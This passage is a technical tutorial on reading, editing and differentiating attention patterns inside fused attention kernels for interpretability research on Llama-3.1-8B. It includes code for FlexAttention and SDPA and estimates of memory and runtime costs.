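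A kernel can't add up the columns as it goes, because it learns a row's final normalization only at the row's last block. Seeger and colleagues wrote Triton code that computes the sums beside an existing fused kernel. They also give a method that needs no new kernel, only a second call to FlexAttention. With the recovery formula, the sum for key j is

```
w_j = sum over i of P_ij = sum over i of exp(S_ij) exp(-LSE_i)
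```

This looks like attention with the roles reversed, in which key j attends to the queries and query i has the value exp(−LSE_i). So the second call swaps the queries and keys, reverses the mask, and passes exp(−LSE_i) as the values. The kernel normalizes its output y_j, and multiplying by the exponential of the second call's own LSE undoes that:

```
w_j = exp(LSE2_j) y_j
```

Suppose one query has scores of 1 and 2 for two keys, and another has scores of 3 and 0, with no mask. The weights are 0.269 and 0.731 for the first query, and 0.953 and 0.047 for the second, so the first key receives 1.222 in total. In the second call, that key attends to the two queries with scores of 1 and 3, which gives weights of 0.119 and 0.881. The two values are exp(−2.313) = 0.0989 and exp(−3.049) = 0.0474, so y is 0.0536. Multiplying y by the exponential of the second call's LSE, 22.80, recovers the first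 key's total of 1.222.

The two calls take at most twice as much compute as one. In 16-bit precision, Seeger and colleagues also subtract the average LSE before exponentiating and correct for it afterwards, to keep the numbers in a safe range.

Column sums favor early tokens, because more queries can attend to them. If every query in a 1,000-token prompt spread its weight evenly, the first token would receive 7.49 in total and the last 0.001. Seeger and colleagues therefore tried dividing each sum by the number of queries that contributed to it, which raised the score on one question-answering test with 128,000 tokens from 16.3 to 38.5. The original H2O rule, which pools the sums across a batch, scored 37.0 without the division, so the evidence that the division is needed is mixed. The division also doesn't remove the bias, since with evenly spread attention the first token would still average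 0.0075 and the last 0.001. For interpretability, comparing each sum with what even attention would give is probably more informative.

### Making the kernel output the pattern

As in the second FlexAttention call, we can get other quantities out of a fused kernel by choosing the values. If we use an identity matrix as the values, the output is the attention pattern itself. A head's output for query i is the sum of P_ij v_j over all keys j. With identity values, v_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, so entry j of the output is P_ij.

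For a prompt of T tokens, the identity matrix has T columns, while Llama's value matrices have 128. We therefore pass the identity matrix in blocks of 128 columns, which takes T/128 calls, rounded up. That is 8 calls for 1,000 tokens and 128 calls for 16,384.

With four keys and values of width two, the first call uses the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and returns (0.087, 0.237) for the example query. The second call uses (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and returns (0.644, 0.032). Both calls include all four keys in the softmax, so these are the model's attention weights, not weights relative to a subset of the keys.

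In Transformers, the calls can go inside a registered attention function, with `sdpa_mask` as before:

```
def identity_sdpa(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                  store=None, **kwargs):
    def run(v):
        return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, v,
                                      attention_mask, **kwargs)
    if store is not None and module.layer_idx in store:
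        T, d = value.shape[2:]
        parts = []
        for start in range(0, T, d):
            n = min(d, T - start)
            i = torch.arange(n, device=value.device)
            V = torch.zeros_like(value)
            V[:, :, start + i, i] = 1
            parts.append(run(V)[0][..., :n])
        store[module.layer_idx] = torch.cat(parts, -1).transpose(1, 2)
    return run(value)
```

The stored tensor has the usual shape, [batch, head, query, key]. Every call uses the same function, mask and scale as the real one, so there is no separate attention formula to get wrong. This makes the trick a good reference for testing a faster recomputation.

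This method is inefficient for reading long patterns in full. Each call computes all the scores again, so for 1,000 tokens the 8 calls need about 16 times as many multiplications as computing the scores once. The complete pattern also takes as much memory as in eager attention. But if only certain keys matter, a single call returns the weights on any 128 of them, for every query and head.

PyTorch's FlashAttention backend requires queries, keys and values to have the same width, of at most 256. Wider values would reduce the number of calls, but SDPA would then switch to another backend, so the pattern would no longer come from the kernel under study. FlexAttention accepts values with a different width from the queries and keys.

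Shortening the queries can misalign the causal mask, because PyTorch's `is_causal` option lines up the first query with the first key. If we passed only the last four queries of a prompt, the kernel would treat them as positions 0 to 3 and mask out nearly all the keys. It's simplest to pass all the queries and keep the rows we want.

The values can also mark groups of tokens. If every token in a paragraph gets the same vector, with a 1 in the place assigned to that paragraph and 0s elsewhere, the output is the total weight each query gives each paragraph. In the four-key example, grouping the first two keys and the last two gives (0.324, 0.676). For a prompt of 16,384 tokens in 100 paragraphs, this takes one call instead of 128, and the full pattern never has to be stored in memory.

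## Editing attention and taking gradients through it

The methods so far copy tensors from a run without changing it. An intervention has to change a tensor before the model uses it. Setting entries of `out.attentions[5]` to zero after a run with eager attention and `output_attentions=True` has no effect, because the model has already multiplied the pattern by the values and computed its output. A forward hook on the attention module also runs too late to edit the pattern, since Llama's layers discard any weights the hook returns and use only the attention output. Neither mistake raises an error, so it's worth checking that the logits changed.

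### Replacing a head's output

The simplest edits act on z and work with any fused kernel. A pre-hook on the output projection can switch off one head:

```
def edit_z(module, args):
    z = args[0].unflatten(-1, (32, 128)).clone()
    z[:, :, 13] = 0              # or: z_other[:, :, 13]
    return (z.flatten(-2),)

o_proj = model.model.layers[5].self_attn.o_proj
handle = o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(edit_z)
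logits = model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The alternative in the comment replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, saved as `z_other`. TransformerLens demonstrates this kind of swap, called activation patching, on the whole residual stream. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, and the swap is only meaningful if the positions correspond.

Replacing z shows whether a head matters, but not whether its pattern or its values were responsible. Separating the two requires editing the scores or the pattern.

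### Blocking positions with a mask

SDPA takes an optional `attn_mask`, which can stop chosen queries from attending to chosen keys. If the mask is floating-point, SDPA adds it to the scores before the softmax. In a boolean mask, `True` marks the allowed pairs, whereas in the padding mask of PyTorch's older `MultiheadAttention` module, `True` marks the tokens to exclude.

SDPA can't use its FlashAttention backend with a mask. The warning for this case is in *sdp_utils_cpp.h*, a PyTorch header file with a copy on the package-hosting site Gemfury. On NVIDIA GPUs, the fused backends that accept a mask are efficient attention and cuDNN, according to a reply to *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?* on PyTorch's forum. NVIDIA's *Attention* says the cuDNN version needs an Ampere GPU or newer. The unfused math backend also accepts masks.

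This code blocks one token for one head and leaves the other layers on their usual kernel:

```
def masked_sdpa(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                allowed=None, **kwargs):
    if allowed is not None and module.layer_idx in allowed:
        assert attention_mask is None      # unpadded prompt, one pass
        attention_mask = allowed[module.layer_idx]
    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
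                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("masked", masked_sdpa)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("masked", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("masked")

T = tokens.shape[1]
allow = torch.ones(1, 32, T, T, dtype=torch.bool, device=model.device).tril()
allow[:, 13, 11:, 10] = False      # later tokens can't attend to token 10
logits = model(tokens, allowed={5: allow}).logits
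```

The call to `tril` builds the causal rule into the mask, because SDPA raises an error if it gets both a mask and `is_causal=True`. The edit starts at query 11 so that token 10 can still attend to itself. This matters more for the first token, which has no other key to attend to.

A mask that edits only one head needs the full head axis, because its values for that head differ from those for the others. With 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, the mask has 32 million entries, as many as the attention pattern that the fused kernel avoids storing. At 16,384 tokens it has 8.6 billion, which take up 17 GB in 16-bit precision. If all the heads can share the edit, a head axis of length 1 makes the mask 32 times smaller, though it still grows with the square of the prompt length.

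Layer 5 now runs a different kernel, so the baseline run should use a mask with only the causal rule. A null result also needs careful interpretation, because information from token 10 can still reach later tokens through other heads and layers.

### Changing scores inside the kernel

FlexAttention avoids the large mask by computing the edit inside the kernel. The user writes a score function, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) gives its arguments as one score plus the indices of the prompt, query head, query and key. The kernel applies the function to each score before the softmax. With the causal block mask from the previous section, the same edit becomes:

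```
head  = torch.tensor(13, device=q.device)
token = torch.tensor(10, device=q.device)
shift = torch.tensor(-float("inf"), device=q.device)

def edit_score(score, b, h, i, j):
    hit = (h == head) & (j == token) & (i > j)
    return torch.where(hit, score + shift, score)

z = flex(q, k, v, score_mod=edit_score, block_mask=mask,
         scale=scale, enable_gqa=True)
```

A registered attention function can make this call for one layer and return `z.transpose(1, 2)`. The baseline should also use FlexAttention, with `shift` set to 0.

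The three settings are tensors because, as PyTorch's *FlexAttention* explains, changing the values in a tensor the function reads doesn't trigger recompilation, which takes seconds. In the newer FlashAttention-4 backend, an ordinary Python number becomes part of the compiled kernel, so each new value compiles another one. Writing the head and token as plain numbers could mean compiling a kernel for each of Llama's 1,024 heads.

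PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that the new backend is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the existing Triton backend on compute-bound workloads. The new backend runs on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and users select it with `kernel_options={"BACKEND": "FLASH"}`.

Score functions can fail silently during generation with a KV cache. Each new token is the only query in its call, so its index is 0, the condition `i > j` is never true, and the edit does nothing. PyTorch's *FlexAttention Part II* fixes this by adding an offset to the query index. Keeping the offset in a tensor avoids recompiling for every token.

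The shift can also be finite. Adding log c to a score multiplies its exponential by c, which is the same as multiplying that attention weight by c and dividing the row by its new sum. So a shift of log 2 ≈ 0.693 doubles one key's weight relative to every other key.

Attention steering tries to make a model focus on text that the user has highlighted. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* that existing methods need the full attention matrix and are therefore incompatible with FlashAttention. That is true of code that edits stored attention weights, but any method that only rescales chosen weights and renormalizes could instead add a constant to their scores inside a fused kernel.

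Li and colleagues' own method edits the keys before attention, moving them in directions that raise the scores of the highlighted tokens. It works with any kernel, and they report that it adds much less delay and memory use than the strong baselines they tested. It is a less precise experimental tool than a score function because changing a key by δ changes each score by q_i · δ / √d_head, which differs from query to query.

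### Removing a key before or after the softmax

Removing a key from a head has different effects before and after the softmax. Setting the key's score to minus infinity before the softmax spreads its weight over the other keys. Setting its entry in the pattern to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the row no longer sums to 1.

The four-key example had scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Removing the third key gives:

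| Edit | Weights | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087, 0.237, 0.644, 0.032 | 1 | 26.21 |
| Third score set to minus infinity | 0.245, 0.665, 0, 0.090 | 1 | 19.35 |
| Third weight set to zero | 0.087, 0.237, 0, 0.032 | 0.356 | 6.89 |

Zeroing the weight subtracts exactly what the token contributed to the head's output, 0.644 × 30 = 19.32. Setting the token's score to minus infinity shows what the head would output if it couldn't attend to that token.

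The difference is largest for keys with a lot of weight. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, blocking that token multiplies all the other weights by 20. The resulting change in the model's behavior may come mostly from this amplification rather than from losing the first token's own contribution. Zeroing the weight avoids the amplification but can make the head's output much smaller than normal. nnterp's example renormalizes after zeroing, so it is equivalent to setting the score to minus infinity.

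Both results can be computed from the fused kernel's output z. If a is the key's weight and v its value, zeroing the weight gives z − a v. The earlier formula for a deleted key gives the result of setting its score to minus infinity. Removing one token from one head therefore requires only one column of the pattern, which takes little compute to recover using the LSE.

If the same edit can apply to every query, a simpler method is to set the token's value vector to zero with a hook on `v_proj`. This has the same effect on z as zeroing the token's column of the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removes the token's contribution to all four query heads that share the value head.

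### Editing one head's pattern

More complicated edits, such as giving a head the pattern it had on another prompt, need the pattern itself. TransformerBridge and nnterp let users edit it, but they run unfused attention. We can instead let the fused kernel compute every head, then correct the one we want to change:

```
def edited_sdpa(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                edits=None, **kwargs):
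    z, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)
    if edits is not None and module.layer_idx in edits:
        head, edit = edits[module.layer_idx]
        rows = torch.arange(query.shape[2], device=query.device)
        _, P = pattern_rows(query, key, head, rows, kwargs["scaling"])
        V = value[0, head // module.num_key_value_groups].float()
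        change = (edit(P.clone()) - P) @ V
        z = z.clone()
        z[0, :, head] = (z[0, :, head] + change).to(z.dtype)
    return z, None

AttentionInterface.register("edited", edited_sdpa)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("edited", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("edited")

def drop(P):
    P[11:, 10] = 0
    return P

logits = model(tokens, edits={5: (13, drop)}).logits
```

The function recomputes the pattern with `pattern_rows` from the previous section, edits it, multiplies it by the values and overwrites head 13's slice of z with the result. For a 1,000-token prompt, the recomputed pattern takes up 4 MB.

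Multiplying only the change in the pattern by V, rather than the whole edited pattern, keeps the kernel's own values of z in rows the edit doesn't change, because the change there is exactly zero. An edit that does nothing therefore gives exactly the original logits, so you don't need a separate baseline to account for rounding.

The code needs to copy both P and z. Without `P.clone()`, an edit like `drop` would also modify the original P, so the difference would be zero and the intervention would silently have no effect. Copying z keeps the kernel's saved output intact, which the backward pass may need.

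To test whether a head's pattern or its values explain a difference between two prompts, the edit can return a pattern saved from the other prompt. The head then applies that pattern to the current prompt's values. The reverse experiment keeps the current pattern and patches in the other prompt's values, which needs only a hook on `v_proj`.

### Gradients at the pattern and the scores

Gradients estimate the effects of many small edits at once. Let L be the number we want to explain, such as the difference between two logits. The head output is z_i = Σ_j P_ij v_j, so a small change in P_ij moves z_i in the direction of v_j. This gives the formula that the backward kernel uses:

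```
dL/dP_ij = (dL/dz_i) · v_j
```

Changing a score affects every weight in its row, because the weights have to sum to 1. The derivative of the softmax is

```
dP_ik/dS_ij = P_ik (1 - P_ij)    if k = j
            = -P_ik P_ij         otherwise
```

The chain rule adds up the effects on all the weights:

```
dL/dS_ij = sum over k of  (dL/dP_ik) (dP_ik/dS_ij)
         = P_ij (dL/dP_ij - sum over k of P_ik dL/dP_ik)
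```

In the four-key example, let L be the output itself. The gradients with respect to the weights are then the values, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The sum over k is 26.21, so the gradients with respect to the scores are −1.41, −1.47, 2.44 and 0.44. They add up to zero because raising all four scores equally would not change the output. The fourth key has the largest weight gradient but a small score gradient, because it has only 3% of the weight and a small increase in its score moves little attention.

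All of these quantities follow from the queries, keys, values and the gradient at z, and a fused kernel leaves each of them in main memory. This function saves what we need:

```
def grad_tap(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
             store=None, **kwargs):
    z, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)
    if store is not None and module.layer_idx in store:
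        store[module.layer_idx] = (query.detach(), key.detach(),
                                   value.detach(), z)
    return z, None
```

After registering it with `sdpa_mask`, we run the model without `torch.no_grad()` and rebuild the gradients for head 13. Here `a` and `b` are the ids of the two tokens to compare:

```
store = {5: None}
logits = model(tokens, store=store).logits
L = logits[0, -1, a] - logits[0, -1, b]
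q, k, v, z = store[5]
dz, = torch.autograd.grad(L, z)

rows = torch.arange(q.shape[2], device=q.device)
scale = model.model.layers[5].self_attn.scaling
S, P = pattern_rows(q, k, 13, rows, scale)
dP = dz[0, :, 13].float() @ v[0, 13 // 4].float().T
dS = P * (dP - (P * dP).sum(-1, keepdim=True))
```

Calling `L.backward()` would also store a gradient for every weight in the model, about 16 GB for Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit precision. `torch.autograd.grad` returns only the gradients we ask for.

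The entries of `dP` for later tokens aren't zero, even though the causal mask excludes those tokens. They show what would happen if those tokens could receive some attention weight, so they don't belong in a heatmap. The entries of `dS` for these tokens are zero.

Dao and colleagues replace the row sum with (dL/dz_i) · z_i in their backward kernel. The same substitution lets us compute the gradient for a single score from its weight, its value vector, z_i and dL/dz_i.

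**With eager attention.** PyTorch can compute the pattern gradient for all heads directly:

```
out = model(tokens, output_attentions=True)      # eager attention
L = out.logits[0, -1, a] - out.logits[0, -1, b]
dP, = torch.autograd.grad(L, out.attentions[5])
```

This works, even though editing `out.attentions` doesn't, because the returned tensor is the one the model multiplied by the values. The `recording_attention` function from the earlier section saves `.cpu()` copies of S and P, which have no gradient because the logits aren't computed from them. To get gradients, it would have to save S and P themselves. In TransformerBridge, a function passed through `bwd_hooks` receives the gradient at a hook such as `hook_pattern`.

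Eager attention is simpler to use here and makes mistakes less likely. However, PyTorch has to keep the attention pattern of every eager layer until the backward pass, while the rebuilt version needs only the patterns of the heads under study.

**With FlexAttention.** A score function can add a bias tensor that requires gradients. If all its entries are zero, the model's output stays the same, but the bias still receives a gradient:

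```
bias = torch.zeros(32, T, device=q.device, requires_grad=True)
def probe(score, b, h, i, j):
    return score + bias[h, j]
```

The gradient of `bias[h, j]` is the sum of dL/dS_ij over all queries, so it shows whether L would rise if head h attended more to token j. At 1,000 tokens, the bias gradient has 32,000 entries, compared with 32 million for the score gradients. PyTorch's example uses one bias per head, `bias[h]`, which wouldn't work as a probe because it raises all the scores in a row equally, so its gradient is zero apart from rounding.

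PyTorch adds up these gradients with atomic operations, whose order can vary, so repeated runs may differ slightly. Bias gradients require the Triton backend, because the FlashAttention-4 backend doesn't support them. SDPA probably can't compute mask gradients with a fused kernel, since the mask check in Gemfury's copy of the header rejects any mask that requires gradients.

### Gradient-based attribution

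Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches without running them all. If patching would change an activation from x to x′, the estimated effect on L is (x′ − x) · dL/dx. For head outputs, this needs no pattern:

```
effect = ((z_other - z) * dz).sum(-1)       # [batch, position, head]
```

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B at every position. Patching the heads one at a time would take 1,024 forward passes, and patching each position separately would take more.

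Similarly, the pattern gradient can be used to estimate the effect of each pair of tokens, since P_ij × dL/dP_ij estimates how much L would fall if P_ij were set to zero. In the four-key example, it gives 19.32 for the third key, which matches the drop from 26.21 to 6.89. The estimate is exact there because L is z itself, but it is only approximate in a real model because later layers respond nonlinearly.

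Score gradients are less reliable for large changes. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching can miss important queries and keys when attention is saturated, meaning that one key has almost all the weight. Suppose two keys have scores of 10 and 0 and values of 10 and 20. The first has 99.995% of the weight, so the output is almost 10. If a patch lowers the first score to −10, the output rises by 9.999. The gradient with respect to that score is −0.00045, so the linear estimate for the change of −20 is a rise of 0.009.

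*AtP* solves this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key and using gradients only from there on. In the saturated example, this gives the correct rise of 9.999. For queries, the recomputation can use the fused kernel. Each row of z depends on only one query, so a single call with all the patched queries and the original keys and values gives the new output, z′, for every position and head. The estimated effect for each position and head is then (z′ − z) · dL/dz. Keys are harder, because changing one key affects every later query in all four heads that share it.

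Other methods, such as Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, treat attention patterns as constants, so they need gradients that don't pass through the softmax. With a fused kernel, we can do this by passing `query.detach()` and `key.detach()` to the attention function. The output is the same, but gradients flow back only through the values.

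## Memory and time each route costs

At 8,192 tokens, all of Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns take up 128 GiB, while the last row of every pattern takes up 16 MiB. Memory use depends mostly on what the researcher keeps, and less on the choice between eager attention and recomputation. The sizes below use the binary units that GPU tools report, where one GiB is 1,024 MiB, or 1.07 GB.

### How large each tensor is

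The table covers one prompt of T tokens, with H = 32 query heads, G = 8 key-value heads, d_head = 128 and d_model = 4,096. A tensor's size is the product of its axis lengths and the bytes per number, which is 2 in bfloat16 and 4 for the LSE, the only tensor in 32-bit precision. For example, one layer's pattern at 2,048 tokens takes 32 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or 256 MiB.

| Tensor | Values per layer | One layer, T = 2,048 | 32 layers, T = 2,048 | One layer, T = 8,192 | 32 layers, T = 8,192 |
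|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern, or scores | H·T² | 256 MiB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB | 128 GiB |
| One query row of the pattern | H·T | 128 KiB | 4 MiB | 512 KiB | 16 MiB |
| LSE | H·T | 256 KiB | 8 MiB | 1 MiB | 32 MiB |
| Queries and keys | (H + G)·T·d_head | 20 MiB | 640 MiB | 80 MiB | 2.5 GiB |
| Head outputs (z) | H·T·d_head | 16 MiB | 512 MiB | 64 MiB | 2 GiB |
| Per-head results | H·T·d_model | 512 MiB | 16 GiB | 2 GiB | 64 GiB |

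Only the patterns and scores grow with the square of the prompt length. The per-head results are always 32 times as large as z, and on prompts shorter than 4,096 tokens they are also larger than the patterns. So it is almost always better to save z and multiply by W_O later than to save the results.

A batch of eight prompts makes everything eight times as large, and 32-bit precision doubles the size. A TransformerBridge user who omits the `dtype` argument gets 32-bit precision and needs 16 GiB for the patterns at 2,048 tokens.

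### What one layer needs while it runs

The table shows the memory taken up by the data the researcher keeps. Eager attention also needs working space inside each layer, which PyTorch reuses for the next one. In Transformers, the eager code holds the scores in bfloat16, the softmax output in 32-bit precision and the rounded pattern in bfloat16 at the same time. Together they take up 1 GiB at 2,048 tokens and 16 GiB at 8,192, four times the size of the pattern alone. If PyTorch first makes a 32-bit copy of the scores, the peak is five times the size of the pattern.

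HookedTransformer's peak memory use is similar but has a different cause. In the May 2026 code, TransformerLens replaces any NaN in the pattern with zero. During this step, the GPU holds the scores, the old pattern, a matrix of zeros, the new pattern and a one-byte flag for each entry. Together these take up 4.5 times the memory of the pattern alone. Every attention layer also keeps its own causal mask, with one byte for each pair of positions up to the maximum prompt length. For 32 layers and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, the masks take up 2 GiB even if the user caches nothing.

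With `output_attentions=True`, memory use peaks in the last layer, when the GPU holds 31 finished patterns plus working space equal to four more. Together these take up 8.75 GiB at 2,048 tokens and 140 GiB at 8,192. The model's weights take up about 15 GiB, so an 80 GB GPU runs out of memory at about 5,500 tokens. If the researcher keeps only one layer's pattern, or none, the limit is close to 16,000 tokens. Beyond that, even a single eager layer doesn't fit, so discarding patterns afterwards doesn't help.

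When gradient tracking is on, PyTorch keeps much of the working memory for the backward pass. That pass needs both the 32-bit softmax output and the rounded pattern, which together take three times the pattern's memory in every eager layer, or 24 GiB over 32 layers at 2,048 tokens. PyTorch tracks gradients by default, even if the user never calls `backward`. According to TransformerLens, saving each run's loss in a list keeps the intermediate activations of all those runs in memory. Wrapping the run in `torch.no_grad()` or `torch.inference_mode()` prevents this, so a missing wrapper is the first thing to check for when memory use climbs from one prompt to the next.

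These counts leave out smaller tensors, so it's worth measuring the real peak on a short prompt:

```
torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()
start = torch.cuda.memory_allocated()
with torch.no_grad():
    model(tokens)
peak = torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated() - start
print(peak / 2**30, "GiB")
```

The `nvidia-smi` tool usually shows a higher number, because PyTorch holds on to freed memory for later use.

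### The broadcast in TransformerLens

The largest temporary tensor in any of these routes is the one mentioned earlier, which HookedTransformer creates when `use_attn_result` is on. It comes from this line:

```
(z * w).sum(-2)
```

Here `z` has the shape [batch, position, head, d_head, 1] and `w` has the shape [1, 1, head, d_head, d_model]. PyTorch stretches both to a common shape (broadcasting), so the product has T × H × d_head × d_model entries, d_head times as many as the result.

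For GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads of width 64 and a residual stream of width 768, a 1,024-token prompt in 32-bit precision gives a product of 2.25 GiB, while the per-head results take up only 36 MiB. For Llama-3.1-8B at 2,048 tokens in bfloat16, the product is 64 GiB and the results are 512 MiB. Someone who tests a script on GPT-2 may not notice the problem until they switch to a larger model.

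The `einsum` in the earlier procedure avoids the product because PyTorch carries it out as a matrix multiplication for each head, which adds up the products on the chip and writes only the sums. If even the results are too large, a loop can reduce each head before computing the next. Here `z` has its usual shape, [batch, position, head, d_head], and `W_O` is already split by head:

```
length = torch.empty(z.shape[:3], device=z.device)
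for h in range(z.shape[2]):
    r_h = z[:, :, h] @ W_O[h]                     # 16 MiB
    length[:, :, h] = r_h.float().norm(dim=-1)
```

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger uses an `einsum` of this kind in *neuron_explainer/activations/derived_scalars/attention.py* to compute the size of what each head would write for each token it attends to.

TransformerLens once used an `einsum` here too. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.4.1 removed an `einsum` that caused an error when `use_attn_result` was on, and that change may have introduced the broadcast. HookedTransformer's code still had the broadcast in May 2026, and `compute_head_results` still used it in June 2026 for caches from both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge. The measurement above will show whether the bridge's own per-head path is affected in a given release.

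`stack_head_results` has a related problem. Its `pos_slice` argument selects positions, but the function first computes the results for all positions and all layers, and only then applies the slice. Asking for the last position of Llama-3.1-8B at 2,048 tokens therefore still creates the 64 GiB product in every layer and leaves 16 GiB of results in the cache. Without a slice, stacking makes a second 16 GiB copy, and adding the remainder term makes a third. It's much cheaper to slice z first:

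```
z_last = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_z"][:, -1]                      # [1, 32, 128]
r_last = torch.einsum("bhd,hdm->bhm", z_last, model.blocks[5].attn.W_O)
```

This gives the 32 per-head results at the last position, which take up 256 KiB.

The broadcast is also slow. Writing 64 GiB and reading it back takes about 69 milliseconds per layer at 2 TB per second, the top bandwidth of an A100, or 2.2 seconds over 32 layers.

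### How much slower eager attention is

When Dao and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on an A100, the attention step took 5.7 times as long without fusion. The whole model slows down less, because attention is only part of the work. In their full training runs on 1,024-token sequences, GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Megatron-LM and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's code. Megatron-LM also used unfused attention but was more optimized than Hugging Face's code, so part of the gap between Hugging Face and FlashAttention came from other differences in the code. Unfused attention alone probably slowed training by a factor closer to 1.7 than 3.5.

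Those timings are from 2022 and include the backward pass, which many interpretability experiments don't need. Papers on new kernels mostly compare them with older fused kernels, so more recent comparisons with plain attention are scarce. One, by D'Alberto and Sirasao, found a 1.5-fold speedup on an AMD GPU.

A rough estimate for Llama-3.1-8B is possible from memory traffic. In each layer, the eager steps read or write the equivalent of 12 bfloat16 matrices of the pattern's size:

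| Step | Matrices read | Matrices written |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply queries by keys | 0 | 1 |
| Scale | 1 | 1 |
| Add the mask | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax, with 32-bit output | 1 | 2 |
| Round to bfloat16 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiply by values | 1 | 0 |

At 2,048 tokens, this comes to 3.2 GB per layer. An A100 needs at least 1.6 milliseconds to move that much data, or 52 milliseconds for all 32 layers. The model's matrix multiplications take at least another 105 milliseconds at the GPU's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. A forward pass with eager attention should therefore take about 1.5 times as long as one with a fused kernel. At 8,192 tokens, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2.8.

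The H100 has about three times the A100's peak matrix rate but, at 3.35 TB per second, less than twice its memory bandwidth, so eager attention causes a larger relative slowdown there. The estimated slowdown rises to 1.9 times at 2,048 tokens and 4.4 times at 8,192. Real slowdowns are probably smaller, because matrix multiplications rarely reach the peak rate.

For a single prompt, an extra twentieth of a second doesn't matter, and memory is nearly always the tighter limit. Over a million prompts of 2,048 tokens, the extra time adds up to about 15 GPU hours on an A100. Switching only one layer to eager attention reduces the extra time to about 1/32 of that. Recomputing a few attention weights alongside the fused kernel can take even less time, as with the robot-arm head that took 0.8 milliseconds to read.

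### What to do when memory runs out

The easiest way to reduce memory use is to store fewer tensors. By default, `run_with_cache` in TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer` stores nearly every activation, including the attention scores and the pattern. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B at 2,048 tokens, those two alone take up 16 GiB. The `names_filter` argument limits the cache to activations whose names match. NNsight discards intermediate values unless the user calls `save` on them (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*).

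A filter doesn't always free the pattern's memory, because TransformerBridge's code for GPT-2-style models in TransformerLens also stores each layer's latest pattern in an attribute called `_pattern`, whether or not the user asked for it. For GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens in 32-bit precision, the stored patterns from all 12 layers take up 576 MiB until the next run replaces them. Setting the attribute to `None` after each run releases the memory.

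**Reducing inside the hook.** If the experiment needs only the last token's attention, the hook can keep that row and drop the rest. This is easy to get wrong. *attention hook last only*, a piece of research code, stores `full_attn[..., -1, :]` and removes the full pattern from the layer's output, with a comment that this frees gigabytes immediately. But a slice in PyTorch is a view, which shares memory with the tensor it came from. As long as the slice exists, PyTorch can't free the full pattern. Each layer then holds 256 MiB at 2,048 tokens, although the row itself needs only 128 KiB. Copying the row fixes it:

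```
saved[layer] = output[1][..., -1, :].detach().clone()
```

The same applies to a slice that a user saves through NNsight or nnterp. When gradients are on, a row saved without `detach` keeps the whole computation graph that produced it in memory.

If the experiment needs full patterns, they can be stored in CPU memory, which is usually larger. The hook should copy each one as soon as the layer finishes. Calling `cache.to("cpu")` after the run doesn't lower the peak, because the entire cache has to fit on the GPU first. It also builds a complete second cache before dropping the old one, so it frees no GPU memory until it has copied the last tensor. The TransformerLens documentation says that later calculations will be much slower on the CPU, and that `compute_head_results` fails if the cache and the model are on different devices.

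Copying takes time too. A typical connection between GPU and CPU moves at most about 25 GB per second, so copying 8 GiB of patterns takes at least a third of a second, several times as long as the forward pass. At 8,192 tokens, the patterns total 128 GiB, which takes more than five seconds to copy and exceeds the memory of many workstations.

For long prompts, it is better to save the queries and keys while running the fused kernel and rebuild the patterns afterwards. For all 32 layers at 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys take up 2.5 GiB. `pattern_rows` from the earlier section can then compute one head's full pattern with a peak of about 0.8 GiB, compared with 16 GiB for an eager layer. Passing it 256 rows at a time lowers the peak to about 26 MiB. The researcher can analyze each block and discard it before computing the next.

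A researcher who studies only early layers can also remove the later ones, since they have no effect on what comes before them:

```
model.model.layers = model.model.layers[:6]       # keep layers 0 to 5
```

In Llama-3.1-8B, this frees about 11 GB of weights, but the logits are no longer meaningful. HookedTransformer has a `first_n_layers` argument for the same purpose, but TransformerLens dropped it from the bridge's loading function. It also dropped `n_devices`, which spread a model over several GPUs, and its migration guide says the right way to do this with the bridge is still being worked out.

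### Storing statistics for large datasets

None of this is enough for a large collection of text, because the patterns have to be stored. Llama-3.1-8B produces about 8 TiB of patterns for a thousand prompts of 2,048 tokens, but most studies of that size need only a few numbers per head.

The induction score is a good example. An induction head continues repeated text: when a token has appeared before, the head attends to whatever followed it last time. The HeadVis article in the Transformer Circuits Thread defines the score as a head's average attention weight over the query-key pairs where such copying would happen. With eager attention, a hook can compute it for every head and keep nothing else:

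```
t = tokens[0]
pairs = torch.zeros(len(t), len(t), dtype=torch.bool, device=t.device)
pairs[:, 1:] = t[:, None] == t[None, :-1]         # key follows an earlier copy
pairs = pairs.tril()

scores, handles = {}, []
def make_hook(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        scores[i] = output[1][0][:, pairs].float().mean(-1).cpu()
    return hook

for i, layer in enumerate(model.model.layers):
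    handles.append(layer.self_attn.register_forward_hook(make_hook(i)))
with torch.no_grad():
    model(tokens)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

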